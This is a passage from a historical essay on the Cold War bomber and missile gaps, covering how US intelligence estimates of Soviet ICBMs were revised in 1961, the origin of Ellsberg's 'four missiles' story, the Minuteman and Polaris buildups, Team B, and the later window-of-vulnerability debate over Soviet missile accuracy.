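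In *Of myths and missiles*, Day cites a letter from Dulles to Eisenhower to rebut the defence that nobody had shown Kennedy the intelligence. Dulles wrote that he had briefed Kennedy for over two hours on 23 July 1960, and Johnson, by then Kennedy's running mate, five days later. Soviet missiles were on the agenda both times. When Kennedy asked how the United States stood in the missile race, Dulles referred him to the Defense Department.

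Kennedy did not necessarily learn in July that the gap was false. Day writes that CIA analysts believed there were no more than a dozen Soviet ICBMs. That is close to most agencies' estimate of what the Soviets already had, but the CIA was forecasting 150 for mid-1961. Dulles's letter lists the subjects he covered and gives no missile figures, but if he gave Kennedy the CIA's forecast, it showed the Soviets well ahead of the 65 Atlas missiles in the American plan. Kennedy's October prediction was therefore in line with the official forecast, but he inflated the threat by leaving out how little evidence supported it.

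Kennedy's election did not bring a quick correction either. On 1 December 1960 the agencies reissued their three August forecasts unchanged, and in June 1961 the CIA still expected 50 to 100 launchers. These estimates contradict the NSA memoirist, who thinks the agencies could have told Kennedy at about the time of his inauguration that there was no gap.

In February 1961 Robert McNamara, the new Secretary of Defense, gave reporters a background briefing, and the next morning Kennedy read in the *New York Times* that a defence study had found no evidence of a missile gap. According to Reeves, Kennedy telephoned McNamara in a fury. Time's *The Missile Gap Flap* treated the affair as the new administration's first embarrassment. McNamara was right about the gap, but the intelligence agencies did not reach the same conclusion for another seven months.

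### Proving that missiles are not there

To disprove the missile gap, analysts had to show that the supposed launch sites did not exist anywhere in a very large country. A photograph of one site would have proved that it existed, but photographs of a hundred empty places proved little while most of the likely areas remained unseen.

U-2 flights alone could not settle whether the gap existed. They photographed the two main missile test ranges well but never covered most of the places where the Soviets might have put ICBMs. Eisenhower, worried by Soviet protests and hoping for an arms agreement, also stopped the flights for 16 months at the height of the controversy. On 1 May 1960 Francis Gary Powers took off to photograph suspected ICBM sites at Plesetsk and Yur'ya, among other places. His photographs would probably have settled a good part of the argument, but the Soviets shot him down, and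 the United States sent no more U-2s over their territory.

The replacement was Corona, a satellite that photographed the ground and dropped its film back to earth. It first succeeded on the fourteenth attempt, in August 1960, and that flight produced more usable photographs of the Soviet Union than all 24 U-2 flights together. The pictures were coarser than the U-2's, and the first batch gave no direct evidence on ICBM deployment. A second successful flight, in December, brought back the first satellite pictures of an ICBM site.

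Analysts reasoned that the Soviets would have to put ICBMs near railways, because nothing else could carry such large missiles. Photographs of the test ranges then showed them what to look for, since the launch sites in the field closely resembled the ones on the ranges. By comparing a suspected site with these photographs, an analyst could rule it out. Using satellite pictures taken in June and July 1961, analysts identified two ICBM complexes and ruled out many of the places that the Air Force had suspected.

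The empty sites were puzzling because the Soviets had tested the R-7 repeatedly and it worked. The CIA's historians, Leonard Parkinson and Logan Potter, write that the major flaw in the February 1960 estimate was that analysts took the continued testing as a sign that deployment would follow, not knowing that the Soviets had decided to build very few.

Some of the evidence against the missile gap came from an accident on 24 October 1960, when a new type of Soviet ICBM exploded at Tyuratam during preparations for its first test. The explosion killed Marshal Nedelin, the commander of the missile forces, but Moscow announced that he had died in an air crash. American analysts noticed unusual flights into the range, followed by three months without a launch, and gradually pieced together what had happened. Test flights in February and March 1961 confirmed that the Soviets were developing a missile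 smaller than the R-7, which the Americans called the SS-7. The SS-7 needed far fewer supporting buildings and could be kept fueled, whereas the R-7 had to be fueled shortly before launch. With the SS-7 on the way, the Soviets had little reason to build many bases for the R-7.

Evidence against the missile gap also came from Colonel Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet military intelligence officer who spied for the CIA and the British. In a report of 16 May 1961 he called the gap a hoax. He said Khrushchev wanted the world to think he had a great ICBM force but had practically no missiles, although he would have many in time. Parkinson and Potter judge that Penkovsky's word alone would not have been enough. But it made a very small force believable to people who had been looking for a large one. The CIA had already cut its figure for mid-1961 from 150 to between 50 and 100 in its briefing notes of 8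 May, and said that a strict reading of the evidence could give fewer than 50.

The CIA's June estimate, *Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack* (1961), left open whether analysts had found little because they were still missing the sites or because the Soviets had built few. By early September the CIA had largely settled on the second explanation. Cabell (1961), in *Memorandum from Gen. Cabell to Gen. Taylor*, told the White House on the CIA's behalf that 50 to 100 launchers was "probably too high". He reported that estimates across the agencies still ran from "a few" to 125, and that the CIA now thought the Soviets had chosen to field only a small force of a cumbersome missile while they developed a better one.

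The agencies issued their new estimate, NIE 11-8/1-61, on 21 September. According to the State Department's text, they put the force at 10 to 25 launchers and said they now had good coverage of more than half of the areas where ICBMs were most likely to be.

A rough calculation shows why good coverage of half the area was enough to reject the old forecast. At eight launchers to a complex, the agencies' figure for sites then under construction, 150 launchers would need about 19 complexes. If the complexes were scattered at random, the chance that all 19 lay in the other half would be about one in 500,000, but the chance of missing two complexes would be one in four. Real sites are not scattered at random, but the calculation is consistent with the estimate's range. The low end represented a few launchers at Tyuratam and at one field complex, "perhaps Plesetsk", and the high end allowed for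 a few more that nobody had found.

The Air Force's intelligence chief dissented again. He estimated that the Soviets had about 50 launchers in mid-1961 and would have about 250 in mid-1963. He reasoned that because the R-7 had been available early and had performed well, the Soviets must have deployed it in substantial numbers. Nearly everyone had accepted this reasoning the year before. His colleagues' lower forecast for mid-1963 proved about right.

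The news reached the public within days. On 25 September the columnist Joseph Alsop, who had done much to spread the idea of the gap, reported that the maximum estimate of Soviet ICBMs had fallen from about 200 to well under 50. That autumn Roswell Gilpatric, McNamara's deputy, acknowledged in a speech that American nuclear forces were far stronger than the Soviet ones, according to The American Prospect (1994). Kennedy asked for a history of the episode in 1963.

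### Where the figure of four comes from

Many accounts say the September 1961 estimate counted exactly four Soviet ICBMs. Ellsberg, the best-known source, told The Real News that he was in the Pentagon that month, without clearance for satellite intelligence, when someone broke the rules and told him the new figure: "Not 40, not 160, not 1000, but 4." The American Prospect had printed the same claim in 1994, long before Ellsberg told the story in his book *The Doomsday Machine*.

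The estimate gives a range of 10 to 25 launchers, and the figure of four does not appear in its conclusions. Its writers could hardly have counted four launchers at Plesetsk, since they were not yet sure the site was operational. Parkinson and Potter say that analysts firmly identified Plesetsk as an R-7 base only in 1962, from another satellite flight.

There is nonetheless evidence for the figure of four. In October 1963 the agencies wrote that the Soviets had limited deployment of the R-7 to "four launchers at one complex" (State Department, *Soviet Capabilities for Strategic Attack*, 1963). Parkinson and Potter use the same figure for mid-1960 and mid-1961, based on a later analysis of the whole Soviet programme. Other accounts give six because they include the two launch facilities at the test range. Four may also be too high for those dates, because according to Russian accounts some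 of the Plesetsk pads entered service only in July 1961.

Ellsberg may have heard a figure for one site, or he may have attached a number he learned later to a conversation he remembered. He also recalls the CIA's earlier estimate for 1961 as about 120 and the State Department's as about 160, but in June they were 50 to 100 and 75 to 125. His larger point, that the Soviets had not tried to build a force for a surprise attack, still holds. But the story of the four missiles makes the agencies look much surer than they were. In September 1961 they knew that the large forecasts were wrong, but they still allowed for several times as many launchers as the Soviets had.

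### The missiles aimed at Europe

The same photographs that lowered the estimate of the Soviet ICBM force confirmed that the Soviets had a large number of shorter-range missiles. In September 1961, the agencies estimated that the Soviets had 250 to 300 operational launchers for missiles with ranges of 700 and 1,100 nautical miles. Most were in the western Soviet Union, within reach of NATO targets from Norway to Turkey, and others could hit the Middle East, Japan and Korea. Analysts had firmly identified about 50 sites, with some 200 launch pads, in a belt from the Baltic to southern Ukraine.

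The total was almost the same as in June, but the agencies were now much more confident in it. They had wrongly thought that these missiles moved with mobile units; the photographs showed fixed sites. Khrushchev's claims of great striking power were therefore true for Europe but mostly false for the United States. The Soviet bomber force had followed the same pattern a few years earlier.

The agencies expected this force to level off at 350 to 450 launchers in 1962 or 1963, including a new missile with a range of 2,000 nautical miles. By October 1963 they had identified about 675 launch positions. They admitted they still found it hard to understand why the Soviets wanted so many.

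## Did the false gaps cause the American buildups?

Within days of the September 1961 estimate that lowered the count of Soviet ICBM launchers to between 10 and 25, Robert McNamara asked Kennedy to plan for 1,000 Minuteman missiles by mid-1967 (*Draft Memorandum From Secretary of Defense McNamara to President Kennedy*). The Minuteman was a new ICBM that burned solid fuel, so crews could keep it in an underground silo and fire it at short notice. McNamara knew by then that the Soviets were behind, so the usual story that Americans built missiles to close a perceived Soviet lead cannot be the whole explanation.

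Comparing American plans from before, during and after each scare can help show what the false gaps caused. A scare cannot have caused purchases the Air Force had already planned, and anything the government added after learning that the gap was false needs another explanation.

### The B-52

In 1955, after weeks of conflicting reports about American and Soviet air power, the Secretary of the Air Force announced that Boeing would speed up B-52 production by 35 percent. According to TIME, this would give the United States its planned eleven groups of heavy jet bombers, about 500 aircraft, by 1958 instead of 1959.

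The administration then hesitated. In January 1956 the magazine *Aviation Week* complained that the new budget stretched out bomber production, according to *U.S. Air Power Criticised*, a report in the New Zealand newspaper archive Papers Past. But shortly before that spring's Senate hearings on air power, Secretary of Defense Charles Wilson raised the production goal from 17 B-52s a month to 20. Boeing was then building about six a month, according to TIME's *Defense Airplane Slowdown*, and expected to reach the new rate in early 1958.

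This did not satisfy General LeMay, who asked in June for an extra $3.8 billion a year for several years, when Strategic Air Command's share of that year's budget was $5 billion. The chairman of the Senate subcommittee on defence spending said he was willing to "give it all to them", according to The Press' *Strategic U.S. Bombers* (1956). Wilson called even a Democratic proposal for $1.16 billion "phony" and said the Bison was vastly inferior to the B-52, according to Papers Past's *Extra Money Held Unnecessary*. The Senate still voted nearly $1 billion more than the administration wanted, and Democrats demanded that the Air Force spend it on B-52s, another report in Papers Past says. At $8 million an aircraft, the extra money would have paid for about 120 B-52s.

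The White House used that July's U-2 photographs to refuse requests for additional B-52s. In 1957, before the extra aircraft had been built, Wilson cut the production goal from 20 a month to 15, saying publicly that American intelligence had overrated Soviet production. TIME called the rate of 20 "theoretical" because Boeing had never come near it.

Wilson had other reasons for the cut. Slower production would leave the Air Force with fewer old models when an improved B-52 became available. He also cut the goal for tankers, which the Air Force badly needed, so he probably wanted to save money as well. The administration was shrinking the Air Force as a whole. A 1957 National Security Council record, published by the human rights group ICAAD, shows a plan to go from 137 combat wings to 103 in two years.

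Even so, the B-52 force ended up larger than the 1955 plan. By August 1961 the government had approved 14 wings (Lemnitzer, 1961, *Memorandum from Gen. Lemnitzer to McNamara, August 7*), which would have 630 aircraft according to McNamara's figures. That was about 130 more than planned, close to the number the Senate's extra money would have bought, though this may be a coincidence. The scare can have added roughly 130 aircraft at most to the final force, and some of the increase might have happened anyway because the B-52 was replacing the older B-36.

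Fear of the Soviet Union helped to build the American bomber fleet, but the bomber gap came too late to start the buildup. Popular accounts say the United States answered the gap with a fleet of more than 2,500 bombers. In mid-1961 McNamara counted 1,720, including 555 B-52s and 1,125 B-47s, so B-52s could have made up little more than a fifth of a fleet of 2,500. The B-47 was a medium bomber that entered service in 1951, four years before the Moscow air display. Knaack (1988), in *Post-World War II Bombers, 1945-1973*, writes that "rising world tensions" led the Air Force to hurry B-47s into production before they were suitable, and that it then had to rework them.

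In 1961 the Air Force was still asking for another wing of B-52s. McNamara refused, and so did General Lyman Lemnitzer, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. McNamara argued that missiles could attack most targets better than bombers could, and that the wing, with its tankers and air-launched missiles, would cost as much as 250 Minutemen.

### From Eisenhower's missiles to Kennedy's

Eisenhower expanded missile programmes during the missile scare but tried to hold down total military spending. Within a military budget of about $41 billion, he funded missiles, bombers and space research by tightening spending on other parts of the armed forces, according to a newspaper page in Weber State University's *Ike Maps $800 Million Boost*. In January 1961, just before he left office, his administration set goals of 540 Minutemen by mid-1964 and a total of 19 Polaris submarines, according to the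 State Department's *Summary of Print Volume VIII*. Each submarine carried 16 missiles.

The table compares these goals with McNamara's plan of September 1961 and with what the Air Force and Navy wanted. Atlas and Titan were the older, liquid-fuelled ICBMs. The Polaris figures are for missiles.

| Missile | In service, mid-1961 | Eisenhower's goal | McNamara's plan, mid-1964 | McNamara's plan, mid-1967 | Services' proposals, mid-1967 |
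| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Atlas | 36 | – | 135 | 117 | 117 |
| Titan | 6 | – | 114 | 114 | 132 |
| Minuteman, in silos | 0 | 540 by mid-1964 | 600 | 900 | 2,300 |
| Minuteman, mobile | 0 | – | 0 | 100 | 300 |
| Polaris | 80 | 304 in total | 288 | 656 | 720 |

For mid-1964, McNamara wanted only 60 more Minutemen than Eisenhower had planned. Most of Kennedy's additions were for later years, and Eisenhower might also have ordered more missiles for those years if he had stayed in office. Comparing the two presidents' plans therefore probably overstates how much the change of president mattered.

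The new administration did speed up the buildup in its first month. It brought forward the schedule for five Polaris submarines by ten months, and on 20 February McNamara recommended adding $2 billion to the defence budget. He also proposed doubling Minuteman production capacity so that the government could order more missiles later.

That same month, McNamara told reporters that there was no evidence of a missile gap. A senior defence official who took office with him told WGBH, the Boston public broadcaster, that they had concluded by February or March that the gap was in America's favour. The official was speaking long afterwards, but his account fits McNamara's statement.

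McNamara put the Polaris submarines first because the Soviets would find them hard to destroy. That was a good reason to want them even if the Soviets had few missiles, since American bombers sat close together on unprotected bases. The fear of a gap drew attention to this real weakness, but it also helped elect a president who had promised to do something about the gap. These two effects are hard to separate in the decisions of February 1961.

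### Why the plan for 1,000 survived

McNamara had sent a draft of his plan to the Air Force on 29 August, more than three weeks before the September estimate. Some of his figures for Soviet forces seem to have been old. He put the current Soviet force at 25 to 50 launchers, where 25 was the top of the agencies' new range and 50 was the Air Force's dissenting figure. His worst case was an Air Force forecast of about 850 Soviet ICBMs in mid-1964, although the Air Force now expected only about 250 in mid-1963.

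But the administration had plenty of time to change the plan. *Memorandum from Gen. Taylor to President Kennedy, November 13* reported that most of the advisers who had reviewed the plan thought the proposed forces were larger than military needs could justify, especially given the newer intelligence. The government already had 600 Minutemen on order. McNamara proposed ordering 100 more in the next budget, and the Air Force wanted 600 more.

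The advisers had noticed a weakness in McNamara's analysis, which compared his own force only with the larger one the services proposed. He had found that the extra weapons would cost about $10 billion over five years and achieve little. In his middle case for 1967, either force could destroy 79 percent of the industrial floor space in the largest Soviet cities in retaliation for a Soviet attack. By the same reasoning, a smaller force might do nearly as well, but he gave no figures for one.

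Carl Kaysen, a White House aide, had argued about this with Alain Enthoven, one of McNamara's analysts. Enthoven wanted enough weapons to reach the "flat of the curve", the point where more weapons do little additional damage. In an interview for WGBH's *War and Peace in the Nuclear Age*, Kaysen pointed out that someone still has to decide how flat the curve must be. He and his colleagues thought 500 or 600 missiles would be enough. That was close to both Eisenhower's goal and the number already on order, so in practice the choice was whether to stop there.

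McNamara had a military argument for continuing the buildup, now based on a forecast of what the Soviets might build later rather than the belief that they were already ahead. He wanted American forces to be able to absorb a Soviet attack and then strike the remaining Soviet bombers and missiles, while keeping enough weapons in reserve to destroy Soviet cities. The number of weapons needed depended on how many missile sites the Soviets would have. He assumed that they might have between 400 and 1,100 hardened ICBM sites by 1967, although he acknowledged that there was no evidence yet that they were hardening any.

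Planning for a future threat was reasonable, since the Soviets would clearly build more missiles, but the need for so many Minutemen so soon is less clear. McNamara was expanding production capacity to more than 60 missiles a month, and new missiles would take about 26 months to deliver. He told Kennedy he was confident of detecting a larger Soviet buildup in time to respond. If he was right, the spare capacity was already a hedge against such a buildup.

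Kaysen thought that much of the rest was due to politics, including Kennedy's campaign promises, what Democrats in Congress had said during the campaign, and the Air Force's demands. He had been on the losing side and was speaking 25 years later, but Taylor's memorandum supports him. Taylor warned Kennedy that even McNamara's plan might look small to the public, because many Americans had come to believe that national security required ever more missiles. He said the government would have to argue for the first time that it was approaching the number it needed. Desmond Ball's book on the programme, *Politics and Force Levels* (1980), also attributes the size of the force more to politics than to strategic analysis.

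The Air Force pushed very hard for more Minuteman missiles. Roswell Gilpatric, McNamara's deputy, recalled that it first talked of several thousand and later asked for 2,000, and that months of argument ended in a recommendation of 1,000. In the American Archive of Public Broadcasting's *War and Peace in the Nuclear Age; Interview with Roswell Gilpatric, 1986* (1986), he says that Air Force officers won over Arthur Goldberg, the Secretary of Labor, when he visited the missile bases to settle some strikes, and that Goldberg went straight to Kennedy to say McNamara was wrong. Gilpatric thought the Air Force was partly worried that the Navy was getting ahead of it with Polaris, which was a reason to want missiles whatever the Soviets had.

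The Air Force's case for more missiles no longer depended on a Soviet lead. In LeMay (1961), *Memorandum from Gen. LeMay to SAFS, September 18*, the Air Force's chief of staff asked for more missiles than McNamara was offering and complained that McNamara's analysis assumed a Soviet threat "of unrealistic dimensions". The complaint is surprising because the Air Force had spent years forecasting more Soviet missiles than anyone else. The likely reason is that a large, well-protected Soviet force made extra American missiles look useless. In McNamara's middle case for 1967, his force would destroy 7 percent of the hardened Soviet sites, and the services' much larger force would destroy only 25 percent. Extra missiles would do better against a smaller Soviet force. LeMay also wanted to be able to strike first if a Soviet attack was clearly coming, which is easier when the enemy has few missiles.

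The other services did not back the Air Force. For the 1963 budget, the Army and Navy chiefs recommended at most 100 more Minutemen, the number McNamara chose, and Lemnitzer recommended at most 300 and advised against fixing a final total yet. McNamara therefore had some military support for resisting the Air Force on the next order. A plan for 1,000 also let him say he was still building missiles while refusing to build 2,000 or more. The Minutemen meant to travel by rail were already in doubt by November, and the United States eventually stopped at 1,000 missiles in silos.

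Kennedy questioned the size of the buildup. By December 1962, he had known for more than a year that there was no Soviet lead. At a budget meeting that month, he went through the bombers, submarines and missiles the country already had and said, "I don't see quite why we're building as many as we're building", according to the National Security Archive's *Meeting on the Defense Budget* (1962).

In another recorded conversation, published in the JFK Library's *50th Anniversary of the Missile Gap Controversy*, McNamara called the missile gap a "myth" that had done great harm. He blamed emotional but patriotic people in the Pentagon, and said he would not give them grounds for creating another one. Kennedy joked that he had helped spread the myth himself, as "a patriotic and misguided man". An official who worries about another such myth has a reason to avoid looking weak on missiles, even when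 he knows that the country has enough, though McNamara may have meant only that he would be careful with intelligence figures.

### What the Soviets did about the American lead

Kennedy's advisers asked in November 1961 whether the buildup might lead the Soviets to build many missiles they otherwise would not. Taylor called this question difficult to analyse with any confidence. He suggested that the administration could stress, when presenting the budget, that the American buildup was slowing down.

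By then the administration had publicly announced its nuclear superiority, in a speech that Gilpatric gave on 21 October 1961 and Kennedy had read beforehand. Gilpatric recalled that the speech was meant to show the Soviets that the United States would stand firm over Berlin and to persuade the NATO allies to strengthen their conventional forces.

The speech exposed a bluff that Khrushchev had kept up for years. At the JFK Library, the historian Tim Naftali described how Khrushchev decided in late 1959 that the Soviet Union was spending too much on its military. He cut conventional forces and put the money into strategic missiles that would take years to develop. Until they were ready, the Soviet Union would be behind, and he feared the Americans would take advantage if they found out. He may have known how well the bluff was working. The historian John Prados said at the same event that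 the Soviets had recruited an American officer, William Whalen, who had access to the National Intelligence Estimates.

In 1962 Khrushchev sent nuclear missiles to Cuba. The American lead may have contributed to this decision, because the Soviets had few ICBMs but hundreds of shorter-range missiles that could reach the United States from Cuba. Khrushchev said in his memoirs that he mainly wanted to protect Cuba from an American invasion, but that the missiles would also have evened up the balance of power. Historians still argue about how much each motive mattered.

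Even if the balance of power was Khrushchev's main motive, the missile gap had added little to the American lead by then. McNamara's figures for mid-1962 show 1,565 bombers, 126 Atlas and Titan missiles, 96 Polaris missiles and no Minutemen. Nearly all of these came from programmes Kennedy inherited. The first Minutemen became operational in October, during the crisis. Khrushchev may have been reacting to American plans as well as to the forces he faced, but he was weak in 1962 largely because he had decided not to build many of his first ICBMs.

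The link to the later Soviet missile programme is also uncertain. By the early 1970s the Soviets had about 1,500 ICBMs and the Americans had 1,054. Khrushchev had committed himself to missiles in 1959, before Kennedy was elected, so a large Soviet force was probably coming in any case. The American buildup and the humiliation over Cuba may each have made it larger. But the Soviets went well past the American number, so they were not simply matching it. According to Naftali, Soviet records show that the leadership feared an American attack and was not seeking the ability to strike first. That fear could have made the Soviets respond strongly to the Minuteman, but they were already afraid when Eisenhower was president.

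### What the false belief changed

The false gaps started few of the American weapons programs. The B-52 was in production before the 1955 air display, and the government had begun work on Atlas, Titan and Polaris before the Soviets tested an ICBM. The Minuteman is a possible exception, because the Defense Department approved its development in February 1958, four months after Sputnik, though research on solid fuel had begun earlier.

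The scares had more effect on the timing of the buildups. The 1955 bomber scare sped up B-52 production, and the missile scare was probably one reason for the faster Polaris schedule in 1961. Wilson also raised the B-52 goal in 1956, but he cut it the next year.

The missile gap's most lasting effect may have been to make it politically hard for Kennedy to stop ordering more missiles and submarines. If he had followed his staff's advice and kept to those already on order, the United States would have had about 400 fewer Minutemen and 12 fewer Polaris submarines than McNamara planned for 1967. At the prices the administration was using, these additional weapons would have cost roughly $4.5 billion, about a seventh of planned spending on long-range nuclear forces between 1963 and 1967. The missile gap can account for only part of the increase, since the Air Force wanted the missiles anyway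 and McNamara had a military use for them.

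## Are rivals overestimated more often than they are underestimated?

The bomber gap and the missile gap are famous because they were false. People tend to forget accurate forecasts and to remember underestimates as surprises rather than as forecasting errors. Across a wider set of cases, American estimates erred in both directions, sometimes in the same document.

Many of these errors never became public quarrels. *Estimating Soviet Military Intentions and Capabilities*, by the former State Department official Raymond Garthoff, lists several from the 1950s. US intelligence agencies expected too many Soviet submarines, aircraft carriers and all-weather fighters, but too few medium bombers. They also underestimated Soviet military spending and production of enriched uranium. Their estimate of Soviet military manpower stayed between 4 and 4.5 million through the early and middle 1950s, while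 actual manpower rose from under 4 million in 1948 to nearly 6 million in 1952–53, then fell back to about 4 million.

In January 1960 Khrushchev announced that the Soviet Union had 3.6 million men under arms, while the American estimate was 4.3 million. The CIA pressed the military services to justify their figures in detail, and in many cases they could not. By May the agencies had agreed that Khrushchev's number was "substantially correct", although he was exaggerating his missile force at the time.

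### The German and Soviet atomic bombs

In June 1942 Hitler decided not to rush the German bomb project that American scientists feared. According to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, his armaments chief, Albert Speer, and the project's physicists expected a bomb to take three or four years, too long to affect the war, and Germany needed the materials and labour elsewhere. Their estimate was reasonable, since the United States, with far more to spend, tested its first bomb three years later, in July 1945. The American scientists were wrong about what Germany had decided to do, but right that someone could build a bomb in that time.

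The American project cost 0.4 percent of gross domestic product in 1944. The *Bulletin* article argues that better intelligence in 1942 could have reduced the need for it. That may overestimate what intelligence could have achieved, because even a perfect report of the June decision would have described a choice that Hitler could reverse, and the Americans would have had to keep checking that he had not.

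The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949. American intelligence had estimated that mid-1953 was the most probable date and mid-1950 the earliest possible. Ryan and Keeley (2017), in *Sputnik and US Intelligence*, attribute the early test partly to secrets stolen from Los Alamos, where the Americans designed their bomb. According to the *Bulletin* article, the Soviets could not have built a bomb so quickly without an American project to steal from. If so, the exaggerated fear of Germany, by motivating the American project, helped cause the underestimate of the Soviet Union.

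The agencies then overestimated the Soviet arsenal instead. In August 1950 a CIA memorandum credited the Soviets with 25 atomic bombs that they could use against the United States, but according to Garthoff they had no stockpile of ready weapons that year. In April, NSC 68, the paper that set out American policy for the Cold War, had used a forecast of 200 Soviet bombs by mid-1954 to identify 1954 as the year of greatest danger. That forecast was also somewhat inflated, and in November the agencies raised it to 245.

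### The Soviet missile buildup of the 1960s

After cutting their ICBM forecasts in September 1961, the agencies continued to forecast slightly too many for a while. In March 1963 they expected 250 to 325 Soviet launchers by mid-1964, as the State Department's *Soviet Military Capabilities and Policies, 1962–1967* (1963) shows. By October they had noticed that the Soviets interrupted deployment in 1962, and they reduced the figure to between 205 and 235. For mid-1965 they forecast 250 to 350, according to the State Department's text of the October estimate.

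The real force levelled off at 209 launchers from 1963 to 1965, or about 224 by a count that seems to include the test range, so the forecast for mid-1965 was still too high. But the same estimate was too low for 1969, and the estimates from the next three years were much too low for the 1970s. The table compares these estimates with Garthoff's figures for the actual force.

| Estimate | Date forecast | Launchers forecast | Actual launchers |
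| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| October 1963 | Mid-1965 | 250–350 | 209 |
| October 1963 | Mid-1969 | 400–700 | 858 |
| October 1964 | Mid-1970 | 400–700 | 1,371 |
| October 1965 | Mid-1970 | 500–800 | 1,371 |
| October 1965 | Mid-1975 | 500–1,000 | 1,601 |
| October 1966 | Mid-1976 | 800–1,200 | 1,601 |

Even the count of 1,371 may be slightly low. Podvig (2008), in *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't*, published Soviet records listing 1,254 ICBMs of the newer types in 1970. If the roughly 200 older launchers were still in service, the total was close to the 1,440 in some other counts.

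Most of the growth came from one fairly small missile, the UR-100, which the Americans called the SS-11. In October 1963 the agencies thought the Soviets would probably develop a new, smaller ICBM and deploy it by 1966 or 1967. But their high forecast for 1969 included only a little over 200 launchers of a new type, and by 1970 the Soviets had 982 UR-100s.

The analysts misjudged how many missiles Soviet leaders would consider enough. They reasoned that a few hundred well-protected ICBMs could deter an attack, and in 1964 they wrote, without dissent, that they did not believe the Soviets would try to match American numbers. Garthoff finds this difficult to understand, since the United States also wanted mainly to deter an attack and had already decided on more than 1,000 ICBMs. The Air Force made the same mistake in 1964, when its dissenting forecast for 1970 was only 600 to 900 Soviet ICBMs.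 In 1961 it had forecast up to 1,450 by mid-1966, a number the Soviets reached only in 1971.

The low forecasts did little military harm, because the United States had already ordered a large force. The Soviets had nearly 700 launchers of all kinds by mid-1967, well within the range that McNamara had planned for in 1961. Pulcini recounts in *Breaking the ONE* that McNamara was still citing the estimates in December 1967 to resist a new bomber that the Joint Chiefs of Staff wanted. McNamara added that the United States could cope even if the threat grew faster than expected.

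### Team B

In 1974 Albert Wohlstetter, a nuclear strategist at the University of Chicago, charged in the journal *Foreign Policy* that the CIA had systematically underestimated Soviet missile deployment. The charge was fair for forecasts made between 1963 and 1968 but not for those made before 1962, and it soon became outdated. A 1989 CIA review found that every estimate from 1974 to 1986 had substantially exaggerated how fast the Soviets would replace their strategic weapons.

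The President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, a panel of outside advisers that included the physicist Edward Teller, shared Wohlstetter's view. In August 1975 it proposed that outsiders examine the secret evidence and write a competing analysis. William Colby, the Director of Central Intelligence, put the board off. His successor, George Bush, agreed in 1976, an election year in which President Ford faced a strong challenge from the right wing of his party, according to the Los Angeles Times (1993).

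But officials had wanted different estimates long before that election. Pulcini describes a dispute in 1969 over the SS-9, a large Soviet ICBM. Secretary of Defense Melvin Laird told Congress that it carried, or soon would carry, multiple independently targetable warheads (MIRVs), which let one missile strike several targets. The claim would have helped justify an American missile defence system, but the CIA would not confirm it. Podvig's records list the SS-9 with a single warhead, and the Soviets fielded no missile with MIRVs until 1974. So the CIA was right to resist, even though its forecasts of missile numbers had been poor.

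The 1976 experiment used three outside panels, which studied Soviet air defence, missile accuracy and Soviet objectives. The name Team B now usually refers to the panel on objectives, led by the Harvard historian Richard Pipes. According to its report, excerpted in the National Institute for Public Policy's *From the Archives* (2025), that panel was to determine whether "a good case could be made" that Soviet aims were more ambitious, and so more threatening, than they appeared to the estimators. Nobody convened a panel to examine whether the estimates were already too alarming.

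Pipes's panel concluded that Soviet leaders did not accept mutual deterrence and were preparing for a third world war "as if it were unavoidable". It warned that within ten years they might expect to be strong enough to challenge vital Western interests by force.

Many of the panel's more specific claims were also wrong. Garthoff notes that it expected the Soviets to have 500 Backfire bombers by 1984, but they had 235, and that it considerably overestimated the aircraft's range. It expected a mobile missile defence system that the Soviets never fielded. It denied that the civilian economy was holding back Soviet strategic forces, although Soviet leaders had just cut the rate of military spending and did not raise it again for nine years. The panel also found it ominous that there was no evidence of a new Soviet method of finding submarines. Strategic Air Command's officers had reasoned similarly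 when they claimed that medieval monasteries housed Soviet missiles.

Garthoff concluded that virtually all of Team B's criticisms of the estimates were wrong. He was not a neutral judge, having opposed Team B's reading of Soviet intentions in the 1970s, but the numbers support his conclusion. Pipes still maintained in 2003 that events had proved the panel right on its main point, that Soviet nuclear strategy differed from American strategy. He was right that they differed, and Soviet plans did call for an all-out offensive in Europe if war came. But a plan to attack once a war has begun is poor evidence that a government expects to win a nuclear war or wants to start one.

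The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *The National Intelligence Estimates A-B Team Episode Concerning Soviet Strategic Capability* (1978) approved of outside review in principle, but found that the choice of members had predetermined the objectives panel's conclusions. The agencies had also sent fairly junior analysts to argue with prominent and articulate opponents. The report did not try to decide which side was right. In a separate statement, Senator Gary Hart called the exercise little more than camouflage for a political effort to make the estimates bleaker.

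The committee thought the two technical panels had been much more constructive, but the errors in the agencies' missile accuracy figures grew after 1976.

### The window of vulnerability

By the late 1970s, many American strategists feared that the Soviets would soon be able to destroy about 90 percent of the American ICBM force by firing as few as 210 of their 1,400 missiles. At ten warheads each, 210 missiles would deliver about two warheads to every American silo. The United States would not have comparable missiles until the mid to late 1980s. Strategists called the years in between a "window of vulnerability", when Moscow might attack or, more probably, use the threat of attack to get its way elsewhere.

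The fear depended heavily on how accurate Soviet missiles were. Accuracy is measured by circular error probable, the radius of the circle within which half the warheads land. In 1974 the agencies estimated this radius at about 470 metres for the first Soviet missiles with MIRVs. Team B challenged that figure, and estimates after 1976 generally assumed about 400 metres. According to Soviet records, the radius was between 650 and 700 metres. Podvig links the revision to Team B, but Garthoff says that when later estimates of Soviet weapons seemed to follow Team B, the reason was new evidence.

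The larger error concerned the improved missiles that the Soviets began testing in 1977. The agencies estimated their accuracy at 220 to 280 metres, but according to Soviet test results it was roughly 350 to 430 metres.

A difference of 140 metres matters a good deal when the target is a silo. If a warhead destroys the silo whenever it lands within a distance R, and its circular error is C, its chance of success is 1 − 0.5^((R/C)²). In 1981 the agencies gave two Soviet warheads a 75 to 80 percent chance of destroying one Minuteman silo. If every missile works and C is 250 metres, that implies an R of about 260 metres. With C at 390 metres, the middle of the Soviet range, the chance for two warheads falls to about 46 percent. Podvig's fuller calculation, which used the actual missiles and the yields of their warheads, found that in 1991 the Soviets had barely reached the capability that American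 intelligence had ascribed to them a decade earlier.

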